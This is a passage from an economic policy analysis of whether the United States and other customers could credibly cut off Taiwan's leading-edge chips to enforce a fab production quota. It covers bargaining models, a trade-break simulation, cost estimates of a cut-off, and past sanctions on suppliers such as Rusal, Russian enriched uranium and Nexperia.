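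If the United States has already used its stronger position to obtain favourable terms from Taiwan, it can't use the same advantage again to obtain compliance with a quota. It could, however, give up some of those gains in exchange, for instance by lowering a tariff. Like the compliance fee described earlier, such an offer could benefit both sides, even if Taiwan were less dependent. Wagner's model assumes that each side knows the other's preferences, and it leaves out third countries. He thought that including them would, if anything, make asymmetry matter less.

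Asymmetry has a more direct effect in *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026). In this model, a trade crisis puts both governments under domestic political pressure, and they settle on a concession by the defender:

*concession = ½ × (defender's loss − coercer's loss)*

The model measures these losses in units of political pressure. If the sums in the previous section's worked example stand in for them, a full cut-off gives ½ × (200 − 300) = −50, so the senders would have to make the concession. The partial sanction gives ½ × (40 − 30) = 5, half of the 10 that the host gains by cheating. The model also allows for a social norm against giving in to coercion. A stronger norm reduces the pressure on the defender and makes the concession smaller.

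Keohane and Nye regarded asymmetry as only a first approximation of bargaining strength. The weaker state may care more about the dispute and be more willing to suffer, as North Vietnam was when the United States tried to coerce it. It may also be more united than a larger state, whose government has to reconcile conflicting interests. In a dispute over a quota, American security officials might favour a cut-off while cloud companies and chip designers lobbied against it. Taiwan's chip industry would presumably oppose any step that risked a cut-off.

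But a dependent state may also comply without a threat. Baldwin calls this the rule of anticipated reactions, and suggests that a Japan dependent on Saudi oil might adjust its position on the Arab–Israeli dispute before anyone asked. Taiwan might likewise keep to its quota to avoid damaging relations with its largest customers, even if it thought a cut-off unlikely.

### Chokepoints

Later work covered networks as well as pairs of countries. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) argued that some economic networks have hubs through which a disproportionate share of flows must pass. According to a summary in *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a state with jurisdiction over such a hub can deny others access to it (the chokepoint effect) or extract information from it (the panopticon effect).

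This theory is better suited to chips than measures of total trade are, because it attributes exposure to concentration. But it does not clearly favour the senders, because Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States each control a chokepoint for the same accelerators. The panopticon effect might be more useful for a quota, since suppliers of machines and software could help inspectors estimate a fab's output without interrupting production.

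Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger have turned these ideas into formal models. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), a dominant state, or hegemon, threatens to cut foreign firms off from an input unless they accept its demands. A firm accepts if:

*value with access − cost of the demand ≥ value without access*

If a firm is worth 100 with the input and 60 without it, the hegemon can impose demands that cost the firm up to 40.

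The hegemon's power rises steeply as it approaches complete control of an input. Suppose a buyer spends a share *s* of its budget for an input on the hegemon's version. Under a standard formula for inputs that can partly replace one another, losing access multiplies the cost of that input by (1 − *s*)^(−1/(ε − 1)), where ε measures how easily the buyer can substitute other versions. With ε = 3, the cost multiplies by 4.5 when *s* is 95%, 2.6 when it is 85% and 2.0 when it is 75%. The first ten percentage points of diversification therefore reduce the cost increase much more than the next ten.

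Modest production in Arizona would not free the United States from most of its dependence on Taiwan. The United States is the largest buyer of accelerators, so a tenth of world capacity would leave most of its demand unmet. Clayton and colleagues argue that a rival supplier with 10% of the market can blunt much of a hegemon's coercion, but they have in mind medium-sized economies, which could meet most of their needs from that supplier.

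These models also assume away the central difficulty of the mutual hostage problem, which is that the hegemon would lose a lot by excluding TSMC. In the basic model of Clayton and colleagues, each target is one of a very large number of tiny firms, so the hegemon loses nothing by excluding one that refuses.

Their work does suggest how senders might threaten Taiwan with something other than the loss of the chip trade. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026), by the same economists, shows that a hegemon is most powerful when it combines threats across several relationships, such as finance and technology, and responds to a breach in one by cutting off all of them. The hegemon can also choose whom to threaten. In *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026), Clayton and colleagues point out that a coerced government may be able to influence domestic firms over which the hegemon has little direct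 power. Taiwan's government, for example, could enforce a quota inside TSMC's fabs. But senders that carried out a joint threat including chips would still lose access to them, and if they left chips out, they would have to make sure their other sanctions didn't disrupt the fabs.

### Simulating 3,160 breaks in trade

Hirschman thought that a country's dependence turned on how well it could find other buyers and suppliers, but he and most later researchers used trade flows as a substitute for calculating this. Bhattathiripad and Veetil calculate it with a table from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that records who bought what from whom in 2022. The table covers 80 economies and 50 industries. They simulate a break between every possible pair of economies, 3,160 in all:

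1. The break bars all trade between the two countries in both directions, but 10% continues because some traders evade the ban.
2. Buyers turn to their other suppliers of the same kind of input, and sellers turn to their other customers. They fail to replace 30% of the displaced trade.
3. Prices stay fixed, so suppliers ration what they have. An industry that is short of one input produces less, because other kinds of input are poor substitutes.
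4. The shortage spreads to that industry's customers. The calculation repeats until each industry's output matches the inputs it can get.

Of every $100 of trade between the two countries, $10 continues, $63 moves to other partners and $27 disappears. Each country's loss is the resulting fall in its gross output (the value of everything its industries produce, including inputs for one another), as a percentage of what it produced before the break. The asymmetry index for countries A and B is:

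*(A's percentage loss − B's percentage loss) ÷ (A's percentage loss + B's percentage loss)*

The index runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means A is the weaker side. A break between Taiwan and China would cost Taiwan 7.43% of its gross output and China 0.63%. With Taiwan as A, the index is (7.43 − 0.63) ÷ (7.43 + 0.63) = 0.84, which makes Taiwan the weaker side.

| Weaker side | Stronger side | Weaker side's loss | Stronger side's loss | Index |
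|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | China | 7.43% | 0.63% | 0.84 |
| South Korea | China | 5.55% | 0.86% | 0.73 |
| South Korea | United States | 3.26% | 0.20% | 0.89 |
| Japan | United States | 1.91% | 0.24% | 0.77 |
| Canada | United States | 9.30% | 1.01% | 0.80 |
| China | United States | 1.37% | 0.56% | 0.42 |

Relationships as unequal as these are common. In the median pair, one side's percentage loss is 4.4 times the other's, and only about one pair in seven is close to balanced. The United States is the stronger side in all 79 of its relationships, including the one with Taiwan, and China is stronger in all of its relationships except the one with the United States. Taiwan is stronger than 60 of its 79 partners, but the counts for Germany and Japan imply that both are stronger than Taiwan. The balance of trade makes almost no difference, since the country with the surplus is the stronger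 side in 54% of pairs.

The model's main assumptions affect the size of the losses much more than they affect which side would lose more. At least 99% of pairs kept the same stronger side across 13 combinations of assumptions.

To compare their index with actual sanctions, Bhattathiripad and Veetil also compiled 45 decisions to restrict trade in goods between 1998 and 2022 and recalculated the index for the date of each. The stronger side made 32 of the 36 decisions that opened a dispute, but only 3 of the 9 retaliations. South Korea's response to Japan in 2019 was one of the retaliations by a weaker side. The United States and China, which are stronger than almost everyone, made 17 of the 36 opening decisions, but other senders were also the stronger side in 16 of their 19. In a larger database, the sender was stronger in 170 of 185 episodes.

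American sanctions on Taiwan would fit this pattern. The test shows which side tends to impose sanctions, but not whether the sanctions worked or how often governments decided against them because of the harm to themselves. Weaker states sometimes impose restrictions too. India restricted trade with China in 2020, and Pakistan with India in 2019, although each stood to lose proportionally far more than its target.

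### Whether the senders could bear their own loss

These results are compatible with the mutual hostage argument, even though the United States would lose proportionally less than Taiwan. The credibility of a threat depends on how the sender's loss compares with what it hopes to gain, and the index compares only the two sides' losses.

In the worked example, a full cut-off costs the host 200 and the senders 300. Suppose the host's annual output is 1,000 and the senders' is 30,000. The host then loses 20% of its output and the senders 1%, which gives an index of (20 − 1) ÷ (20 + 1) = 0.90 against the host. Although this asymmetry strongly favours the senders, their threat would not be credible, because they would lose 300 for an expected benefit of 120.

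The index also doesn't measure the overall scale of the losses. If a break reduced Taiwan's output by 74.3% and China's by 6.3%, the index would still be 0.84. A government that could tolerate a loss of 0.63% might not accept one of 6.3%.

Much of the asymmetry reflects the size of the economies, because the same dollar loss is a smaller percentage of a larger economy. The larger economy is the stronger side in 94% of pairs. The published figures imply that China accounts for roughly 23% of the 80 economies' combined gross output and Taiwan for a little under 1%. China's 0.63% loss is therefore about twice as large in dollars as Taiwan's 7.43% loss. More than four-fifths of China's loss comes from missing inputs, while about two-thirds of Taiwan's comes from lost customers.

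Whether losses matter more as a percentage of national output or in dollars depends on who is deciding. A finance minister may care about the percentage, since a larger economy can more easily compensate those who lose. A government weighing a cut-off against the value of one agreement on AI has to consider the total loss in dollars. Data-centre owners and carmakers would consider only their own losses, which could be severe even if national output barely fell.

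The smaller economy can also lose a smaller share of its output when it supplies essential inputs. South Korea's economy is a third larger than Australia's, but if the two stopped trading, South Korea would lose about 1.2% of its gross output and Australia about 0.8%. Most of what South Korea buys from Australia is fuel and ores. South Korea would lose about $4.60 of output for each dollar of lost purchases, while Australia would lose about $1.70 for each dollar of lost sales. Leading-edge chips are essential inputs too, but the difference in size between Taiwan and the United States is much greater. The United States produces about 24% of the combined gross output, so it would have to lose at least 24 times as many dollars as Taiwan before Taiwan became the stronger side.

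### What the model misses about chips

The simulation can't isolate leading-edge chips, because the table groups them with computers and other electronics in one industry. The model treats goods within an industry as interchangeable, whoever sells them. In the model, a company that loses Taiwanese accelerator dies can therefore replace many of them with circuit boards or televisions from Malaysia or Mexico. Assuming that buyers and sellers replace 70% of displaced trade may be reasonable for clothing or steel, but it is far too optimistic for 3 nm wafers.

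This probably makes the senders' losses look too small. In the model's median case, a dollar of lost inputs costs the buyer's country $2.70 of output, while a dollar of lost sales costs the seller's country $1.60. If buyers could replace less of the chip trade, both sides would lose more, and the buyers' dollar losses would probably grow faster. The index could still favour the United States because of the country's size.

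The break between the United States and Taiwan is not among the 25 that Bhattathiripad and Veetil list as having the largest combined losses. The smallest combined loss on that list is about 0.09% of the 80 economies' gross output, so the American loss from a break with Taiwan must be below about 0.4% of American gross output. Taiwan would lose the most, 7.43%, in a break with China, so its loss from a break with the United States can't be larger than that. Both limits depend on the model's generous assumptions about replacement. Losses rise almost in proportion to the share of trade that isn't replaced. If that relationship held from 30% to 100%, the American limit would rise to about 1.3%.

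Even that figure spreads the damage over the whole economy. It does not show whether American companies could keep expanding their data centres, and the government might find a halt to that expansion the hardest loss to accept. Loss estimates that model a chip cut-off directly are much larger.

### Taiwan's exposure since 2022

The 2022 data also predate most of the boom in AI hardware. In Taiwan's customs statistics, the United States took about 16% of goods exports in 2022 and about 30% in 2025, when AI servers accounted for much of the growth. The combined share of mainland China and Hong Kong fell from about 39% to about 27%. Taiwan's goods exports were roughly $640 billion in 2025, well over half the size of its GDP.

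TSMC depends more on American customers than Taiwan as a whole does. North American companies provided about 70% of its revenue in 2024 and about three-quarters in 2025. No other group of customers could quickly buy that much leading-edge capacity.

A break with the United States would therefore hurt Taiwan more now than in 2022. It would also hurt the United States more, because the additional exports are largely equipment that American companies want and can't get elsewhere. In the model of Bhattathiripad and Veetil, doubling the trade between two countries roughly doubles both losses and leaves the index almost unchanged. Growth in AI hardware trade has likewise increased what both sides would lose without clearly changing the relative size of their losses.

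Taiwan's most obvious one-sided dependence is on energy, about 95% of which it imports. Natural gas generates nearly half of its electricity, and its gas storage normally holds less than two weeks' supply. Energy exporters could put Taiwan under severe pressure within weeks without boycotting its chips. The United States could not do this alone, since Australia and Qatar have been Taiwan's main gas suppliers. Chip fabs are also among the island's largest users of electricity. Unless Taiwan's government kept them running by rationing power to everyone else, a fuel embargo would soon reduce chip production, and the countries that imposed it would face the shortage they had tried to avoid.

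## What a cut-off would cost the states that ordered it

Published estimates of what the United States would lose without Taiwan's chips range from about 3% to 11% of GDP. Nearly all assume a Chinese blockade or invasion. A deliberate cut-off by Taiwan's customers would avoid some of that damage, such as the losses from fighting and disrupted shipping, but it would still cause the chip shortage, which accounts for most of the loss in a blockade.

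### The main estimates

Bloomberg Economics (2026) provides the most recent full set of GDP estimates. A year-long Chinese blockade of Taiwan would lower US GDP by 3.2%, or about $1 trillion, and world GDP by 5.3%. The first year of a war between the United States and China would lower US GDP by 6.6% and world GDP by 9.6%, or $10.6 trillion.

Bloomberg's economists assumed that losing Taiwan would remove 62% of the world's supply of the most advanced logic chips and 31% of less advanced ones. They modeled the blockade as a 60% cut in the output of smartphones and other advanced electronics, and a 30% cut in the output of cars and home electronics. They then traced the effects on suppliers, such as metal producers that sell to carmakers. Finally, they added 50% tariffs between the United States and China, smaller tariffs between China and US allies, and a jump in financial uncertainty.

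The highest estimate comes from a confidential 2022 report by the consulting firm McKinsey for the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chip companies' trade body. Mickle reports in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* that McKinsey calculated that losing Taiwan's chips would reduce US output by 11%, or $2.5 trillion, and China's by 16%. Of the estimates, this one is closest to a cut-off confined to chips, because McKinsey started by asking what would happen if companies couldn't get them.

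Two other estimates measure company revenue. BCG and SIA (2021) estimated that a complete one-year stoppage at Taiwan's foundries would cost the foundries $42 billion in revenue and the companies that make devices with their chips $490 billion. Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*, based on research from 2022, estimates that a blockade would put $1.6 trillion of revenue a year at risk.

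A 2023 working paper from the US International Trade Commission, a federal agency, found that a major disruption to chip trade with Taiwan would raise the price of logic chips for American producers by 59%, according to a summary by ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank. US chipmakers could increase their output by 5% at most.

| Source | Scenario | Measure | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
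| Bloomberg Economics | Blockade | GDP | First year | US −3.2%, world −5.3% |
| Bloomberg Economics | US–China war | GDP | First year | US −6.6%, world −9.6% |
| Mickle, on McKinsey's report | Loss of Taiwan's chips | Economic output | Not given | US −11%, China −16% |
| BCG and SIA | Complete stoppage at foundries | Device makers' revenue | One year | −$490 billion |
| Rhodium Group | Blockade | Revenue of chip-using industries | Annual rate | $1.6 trillion at risk |
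| ITIF, on the Trade Commission's paper | Major trade disruption | US price of logic chips | Not given | +59% |

### Why the estimates differ

Adding up companies' revenue counts the same parts more than once. If a phone maker buys $500 of components and sells the finished phone for $800, the two sales total $1,300 in revenue but add only $800 to GDP. Rhodium Group estimated revenue at risk, not lost GDP. It assumed that an industry that bought, say, 35% of its chips from TSMC would have 35% of its revenue at risk.

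Rhodium's better-known total of more than $2 trillion also includes about $565 billion of Taiwan's other trade and $270 billion of Chinese trade that would lose its bank financing. A cut-off limited to chips would not affect most of that trade. BCG and SIA's figure is now too low, because TSMC's 2025 revenue was about $122 billion, nearly three times the combined revenue of all Taiwan's foundries when BCG and SIA made their estimate.

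The gap between Bloomberg's 3.2% and McKinsey's 11% is harder to explain, because McKinsey's method is not public. Part of the gap may come from different assumptions about how a chip shortage affects production. In Bloomberg's model, manufacturers keep using whatever chips remain, so their output falls only in line with supply. Bloomberg calculates that the world's loss in a war would exceed 15% if all chip-dependent production stopped instead.

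Bloomberg's model also probably understates the effect on AI hardware. Taiwan makes 62% of advanced logic chips as Bloomberg defines them, but probably more than 80% of those at 5 nm and below, which include the leading AI accelerators. AI server production would therefore fall by more than the 60% Bloomberg assumes for advanced electronics.

Economists who model a disruption as a price increase get much smaller losses. ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026) estimates that a 50% US tariff on imported chips would cost 0.40% of GDP in forgone growth in the first year, rising to 1.94% in the tenth. The first-year loss is an eighth of Bloomberg's figure for a blockade, although the price increase is similar to the 59% in the Trade Commission's paper. Companies willing to pay more can still get chips under a tariff, but many could not get them at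 any price in a full cut-off.

### How a missing chip stops a finished product

Manufacturers need every part of a product before they can sell it, so the scarcest part limits their output:

*cars completed = smallest of (bodies, engines, sets of chips)*

Suppose a carmaker has every other part for 100,000 cars but only 80,000 of a $5 chip that each car needs. The missing chips would normally cost $100,000, but without them the carmaker can't finish 20,000 cars that would sell for $40,000 each, or $800 million in total. It would pay many times the normal price for the chips, but that doesn't help if nobody can supply more. Supply-chain specialists call such a part a "golden screw".

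Losing a low-value input further up the chain can also cause much larger losses downstream. World sales of C4F6, a gas that chipmakers use to etch flash memory, were only about $250 million in 2019. According to BCG and SIA, a severe disruption at one of the top three producers could remove $60–100 million of the gas and cost memory makers $10–18 billion in revenue, because a plant calibrated for C4F6 can't switch to another gas.

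Replacing one chip with another is also slow. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) points out that a company switching chip suppliers must alter its software and have the product recertified. A manufacturer can limit its losses by reserving its remaining chips for its most profitable models, but it will sell fewer products.

In a cut-off, AI servers would probably run short first, because data-centre operators install new accelerators as soon as they can and keep few in reserve. Manufacturers of other products could continue until their chip stocks ran out. Bloomberg expects chip inventories to run down within weeks, while McKinsey thought many of the biggest American technology companies could operate for several months.

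Phone sales would fall next. Bloomberg's analysts estimate that Apple could lose more than 90% of its iPhone sales without Taiwan's most advanced processes, and that global smartphone sales could fall by as much as 80% once shops and distributors had sold their stock. Personal computer revenue would fall less, by 30–40%, because Intel makes many of its own processors.

Carmakers get about 18% of their chips from Taiwan, which puts up to 1.9 million vehicles from BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen combined at risk in 2026. Bloomberg expects that number to fall to about 1 million in 2030 as new fabs open in the United States and Europe. Arms manufacturers need far fewer chips than phone makers do, so governments could keep weapons production going for longer by giving arms manufacturers priority for the remaining stock. Once that stock ran out, arms manufacturers would have particular trouble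 switching to replacements, because testing and certifying them for weapons is slow.

### Shortages that have already happened

The chip shortage of 2021 gives some idea of the damage, although nobody had cut off a major producer. The pandemic had disrupted production and trade, and a power failure in Texas and a fire at a Japanese fab made the shortage worse. European car production fell by about 13% on average, and by nearly 20% in Germany and more than 25% in Italy. The U.S. Department of Commerce cites a projection by the consulting firm AlixPartners that the shortage took 1% off US GDP growth that year. The Center for Global Development's *Shock-Proofing the Semiconductor Supply Chain* puts the losses from reduced output of vehicles, household goods and electronics at up to $500 billion.

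These figures make Bloomberg's estimates look plausible. In its blockade scenario, car production falls by 30%, more than twice the average European fall in 2021, and advanced electronics production falls by 60%.

Memory prices have risen sharply after much smaller interruptions. In 1993 an explosion at a Sumitomo Chemical factory in Japan disrupted 60% of the world's supply of a resin, and the American spot price of memory chips rose from about $30 to $80 a megabyte. In 1999 an earthquake shut down Taiwan's main chipmaking park for six days, which tripled memory prices.

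Orders for AI data centres have outgrown what the three HBM makers can produce, causing the memory shortage of 2026. If a sanction removed one of them, the other two would have little spare capacity to replace its output. HBM is already the largest component expense for accelerator designers, so a further price increase would hurt even companies that still received their orders.

### What would change under a sanction

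Because a sanction would leave the fabs intact, TSMC could keep running them for other customers if the sanctioning states stopped only their own purchases, and it could resume deliveries soon after the ban ended. Bloomberg warns that fabs left idle by a lack of materials could need months to restart exports, so the disruption from a sanction that also blocked TSMC's supplies would outlast the sanction itself.

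Ships would keep sailing through the Taiwan Strait, and the United States and China would have no new reason to impose tariffs on each other. The financial shock should also be smaller. *Scared Strait*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, predicts that the market reaction to a conflict, or to the belief that one was imminent, would far exceed the effect of financial sanctions in the near term.

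A complete year-long cut-off by all of Taiwan's customers would probably cost the world somewhere between 1.6% and 5.3% of GDP, though this estimate is very rough. The upper figure is Bloomberg's estimate of the loss from a blockade. Industries that use chips directly also account for 5.3% of world output, by coincidence, so a 30–60% reduction in their output would cost 1.6–3.2% of world GDP directly. The rest of the blockade loss comes from tariffs and financial stress or falls on these industries' suppliers, whom a sanction would still hurt.

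The loss would also grow the longer the cut-off lasted. At Bloomberg's blockade rate, the United States would lose about $85 billion a month, though less while stockpiles lasted. At the full rate, it would take less than four months for US losses alone to reach $300 billion, the sender cost of a full cut-off in the earlier worked example. After a year, they would total about $1 trillion. If a year-long cut-off had a 30% chance of restoring compliance, it would be worthwhile only if compliance were worth more than $3.3 trillion.

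States imposing sanctions, unlike a country facing a blockade, can choose when to begin. They could wait until their companies had built up stocks, but this would delay the punishment. A three-month stock of AI-related goods would cost the United States about $66 billion, based on the $265 billion of imports that Fortune (2026) reports for 2025. While accelerators are scarce, storing them would also keep them out of data centres, and they would lose value as newer models appeared.

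The cost of the sanction would depend heavily on whether it covered chips inside finished goods. According to AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), direct US chip imports were only $40 billion in 2024. About 10% of the world's chip production reaches the United States inside phones, computers, dishwashers and other goods. A ban on direct chip shipments would miss most of these chips. It would be cheaper than a blockade, but Taiwan would also lose less. A ban that included chips in finished goods would be much closer to the blockade scenario, and customs officers would have to find out where the chips in each product came from.

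Senders could also exempt makers of medical equipment, for example. If some countries stayed out of the sanctions, Taiwan could sell to them instead, which would relieve the world shortage but leave the senders' manufacturers competing with foreign companies that still had chips.

The Atlantic Council and Rhodium Group estimate that full G7 sanctions on China would cost the world economy $3 trillion, according to Magnier in the South China Morning Post. The estimate excludes physical damage from a war, but it is a poor guide to the cost of sanctioning Taiwan because China has a far larger economy and sells a much wider range of goods.

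Bloomberg's war estimates are therefore far too high for a sanction. Its blockade estimates are a reasonable upper bound for the types of damage they cover, provided the cut-off lasts no more than a year. McKinsey's 11% is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on tariffs or a wider war, but it would apply only to a cut-off that was nearly complete and outlasted the senders' stockpiles.

### AI investment and the debt behind it

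Bloomberg's model does not fully capture a fall in AI investment. Its economists warn that American markets and capital spending rely heavily on optimism about AI, and that a crash could make the loss larger than they estimate. The largest US technology companies make up more than 30% of the S&P 500.

This exposure has grown quickly. In an earlier version of the study, described in The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*, TSMC's top 20 customers had a combined market value of about $7.4 trillion. By February 2026, the top ten alone were worth $14 trillion. Trade has grown too, with Taiwan's exports to the United States topping $116 billion in the first five months of 2026, according to the US-Taiwan Business Council's *The US-Taiwan Economic Relationship is on a Roll* (2026). Companies that design their own accelerators also depend on TSMC. It makes OpenAI's first in-house chip, Jalapeño,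 according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

A data-centre developer usually pays for land, buildings and power connections before the servers arrive, often with borrowed money. If it has borrowed $10 billion at 7%, it owes $700 million a year in interest even if it has no computing power to sell. A delay of a few weeks would be a nuisance, but after a year without servers, a developer with little other income might default, and lenders would become less willing to finance other projects. The government could lift the sanction in a day, but doing so would not reverse a bankruptcy.

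Owners of working data centres would be in a better position, because accelerators would become scarcer and they could charge more for computing time. Large cloud companies could use these profits to cover the cost of delays at their new sites, but smaller developers with only unfinished buildings would have no such income. CSIS expects financial distress to substantially harm the wider economy only if a crisis is prolonged.

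A working fab quota would already have slowed the growth of AI computing, so investors would probably have less money tied up in projects that need new chips than they do today. But if they had expected the agreement to collapse or the quota to rise, they might still have borrowed for data centres that depended on future deliveries.

### How long replacement would take

BCG and SIA estimated in 2021 that replacing Taiwan's foundries permanently would take at least three years and $350 billion. A new fab typically takes two to four years to build and bring into commercial production, and it needs 3,000 to 6,000 staff, most of them skilled technicians. Even with TSMC's own engineers and technology, the company's first Arizona fab took more than four years to go from its announcement in 2020 to volume production.

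Replacing TSMC's capacity would now cost much more. If its $265 billion Arizona plan pays for about 30% of its capacity for 2 nm and more advanced chips, the other 70% would cost roughly $620 billion at the same rate, and that would not replace the older processes used to make chips for many cars and appliances. The money might be available, since BCG projects $2.3 trillion of investment in wafer fabrication worldwide between 2024 and 2032. Time is the greater constraint, because if many countries began building fabs at once, they would compete for the same ASML machines and experienced engineers.

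Investment already under way would help only a little. Mickle reports that the United States is on track to spend $200 billion on chip plants by 2030, enough to raise its capacity by half. Because other countries are building too, it would still have only about 10% of the world's semiconductor production. During a cut-off of one or two years, the sanctioning states would have to rely on existing plants, their stocks and any exemptions they had allowed.

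Governments may not appreciate these costs in advance. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise that RAND, an American research institute, ran with US officials, congressional representatives and people from industries that use chips. The players had to respond to Chinese attempts to unify with Taiwan, both peacefully and by force. They found no good short-term options for dealing with the loss of chips, and most had not known how much time and money it would take to replace the supply.

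Leaders who underestimate the cost of a cut-off are more likely to order one, which makes the threat somewhat more believable. They are also more likely to retreat early. Martin and colleagues concluded that supporting Taiwanese resistance could cause economic turbulence too broad and lengthy to be politically sustainable. Public support for punishing Taiwan over a production limit might run out even sooner, because voters could end the shortage by pressing their own government to lift the sanction.

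## What happened when governments sanctioned suppliers they needed

Governments have occasionally acted against suppliers that their own industries depended on. These cases are a rough test of the claim that governments back down when they can't replace the supplier they are sanctioning. None of the suppliers was as dominant as TSMC is in accelerators, yet the governments still avoided long shortages by postponing sanctions, exempting the goods they needed, or negotiating. In some cases they got part of what they wanted.

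### Rusal, 2018–2019

On April 6, 2018, the US Treasury sanctioned the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska and companies he controlled. One of them, Rusal, made about 7% of the world's aluminium, according to Argus Media's *US to lift Rusal sanctions in January*. The sanctions barred Americans from doing business with Rusal, and foreign companies that kept buying from it risked US penalties.

Aluminium prices rose at once. A tonne had cost about $2,000 in London before the announcement. It closed at $2,602.50 on April 19, after reaching its highest price in almost seven years, according to AlCircle's *Lifting of sanctions makes Rusal shares hit the highest at HKEX*. The premium that US buyers pay on top of the London price for extrusion billets, the metal logs that factories press into window frames and car parts, rose by 33% within a week. It was still high the following January (Argus Media,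 2019).

The Treasury began to ease the sanctions after 17 days. On April 23 it gave companies until late October, instead of early June, to wind up their dealings with Rusal, and it offered to lift the sanctions if Deripaska gave up control. It later extended the deadline several times. US sanctions on a person automatically cover any company in which that person owns at least 50%, so the talks focused on how far Deripaska would reduce his holdings.

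They took eight months. Deripaska agreed to cut his stake in En+, the holding company that controlled Rusal, from 70% to 44.95%, and to hand any voting rights above 35% to a trust, according to MetalMiner's *Rusal Back in U.S.'s Good Books*. The deal also required both companies to overhaul their boards and open their affairs to the Treasury. On January 27, 2019, the Treasury lifted the sanctions on the companies but kept those on Deripaska. Aluminium closed the next day at $1,860, 29% below its close on April 19.

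The United States had won only a limited concession. Some of Deripaska's shares went to VTB, a Russian state-controlled bank, and the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT (2019) judged that the sale had little effect on the companies' ties to the Russian government. European manufacturers had pressed for relief. According to Foundry-Planet's *Aluminum falls after Rusal sanctions lifted*, their trade federation had warned the Treasury that permanent sanctions would disrupt the whole industry, and it welcomed the Treasury's response.

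Postponing the deadline helped buyers more than it helped Rusal. Customers could keep receiving metal under existing contracts, but the London Metal Exchange refused to store Rusal's aluminium in its approved warehouses until the sanctions ended. Rusal's sales of billets and other higher-value products fell 32% between the third and fourth quarters of 2018, according to Fastmarkets' *Rusal Q4 profits hit by US sanctions but aluminium production stable* (2019). Manufacturers choosing a supplier for the next year had good reason to avoid one they might soon be barred from buying from.

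A deadline set several months ahead would put less pressure on TSMC, because its customers have no comparable supplier to switch to. They might even order more chips before it took effect.

The American demand was also fairly easy to meet. Deripaska could transfer shares without closing a smelter, and the Russian government did not have to change any policy. Returning to a fab quota might also cost Taiwan little if the breach was small, since it would lose only the profit on the excess accelerators.

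### Russian nuclear fuel after 2022

Most nuclear reactors run on enriched uranium, which contains more of the easily split isotope than natural uranium. Russia has about 44% of the world's enrichment capacity and was supplying about 35% of US nuclear fuel imports in 2024, according to the US Department of Energy.

Washington banned imports of Russian oil within two weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Russian oil had been a small part of American supply and was easy to replace. Congress did not pass a ban on Russian enriched uranium, which is used in nuclear fuel, until April 2024, and the ban took effect on August 11.

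The ban runs until the end of 2040, but the Energy Secretary can waive it until January 1, 2028. The Secretary can grant a waiver only if the buyer has no viable alternative or the import is in the national interest, according to World Nuclear News' *Centrus receives uranium import waiver*. The department said it would count an alternative as available only if the buyer could get it in time and at a reasonable price, The Deep Dive reports. The law lowers the cap on imports under waivers by less than 4%, from 476,536 kg in 2024 to 459,083 kg in 2027.

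American imports of Russian enriched uranium have barely fallen under the ban. Russia provided nearly 27% of the enriched uranium used in American commercial reactors in 2023 and 20% in 2024, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia leads US nuclear fuel imports in 2024 defying enriched uranium ban* (2025). *Kremlin Still Key for US Atomic Power Despite Looming Import Ban* (Marlin, 2026) cites official figures that put the share back at 26% in 2025, the first full year of the ban.

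The United States is paying to replace this supply. In January 2026 the Department of Energy chose three companies to receive $2.7 billion for domestic enrichment (Camacho 2026, *DOE gives 3 companies billions for nuclear fuel enrichment*). Russia could still cause a shortage before the new plants are ready. In November 2024 it restricted exports of enriched uranium to the United States, although it too allowed exceptions.

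The ban is a poor test of whether sanctions can change a supplier's behaviour, because Washington let most of the trade continue and did not offer to lift the ban in return for anything specific. It mainly sets a timetable for ending American dependence. Governments could do the same with chips by building fabs elsewhere before banning Taiwanese chips, but Taiwan would face little penalty for breaching a quota in the meantime. A waiver for buyers without a viable alternative would exempt nearly every leading accelerator.

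### Nexperia, 2025–2026

Nexperia is a Dutch chipmaker owned by Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company. It ships more than 110 billion products a year, mostly simple chips such as the diodes and transistors used in car windows and windscreen wipers. Its factories in Germany and the United Kingdom make most of its wafers. Plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines then cut the wafers into chips, which they package and test. About 80% of its capacity for finished products was in mainland China by mid-2025, according to Hazarika (2025) of the research firm S&P Global Mobility.

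On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the 1952 Goods Availability Act. He said Zhang Xuezheng, Nexperia's chief executive and Wingtech's controlling shareholder, was improperly moving equipment, money and know-how to a foreign company Zhang controlled. The order let the minister block or reverse Nexperia's decisions for up to a year.

In a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), the Dutch minister of economic affairs rejected widespread news reports that the state had seized control of Nexperia. He wrote that the state was acting as a supervisor and that the order required production and exports to continue. Separately, several Nexperia directors went to the Enterprise Chamber, a Dutch court for company disputes, which suspended Zhang and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under a court-appointed manager.

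The Dutch measures did not stop any shipments, but China soon did. According to the timeline in Karremans's *Beantwoording verzoek over tijdslijn* (2025), Chinese officials told the Dutch at a meeting on October 4 that exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants would need a licence from that day.

Estimates of how much carmakers relied on Nexperia vary widely. Hazarika puts its share of the world market for these simple automotive chips at about 5% by revenue, and much higher by number of chips because each one is so cheap. Malay Mail (2025) repeats a German newspaper's figure of 49% of the electronic components used by the European car industry. That figure can't be right for all electronic components and probably describes a much narrower group of parts. Several other companies make equivalents, but carmakers have to test a new part before using it, and a car may contain hundreds of Nexperia's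 chips.

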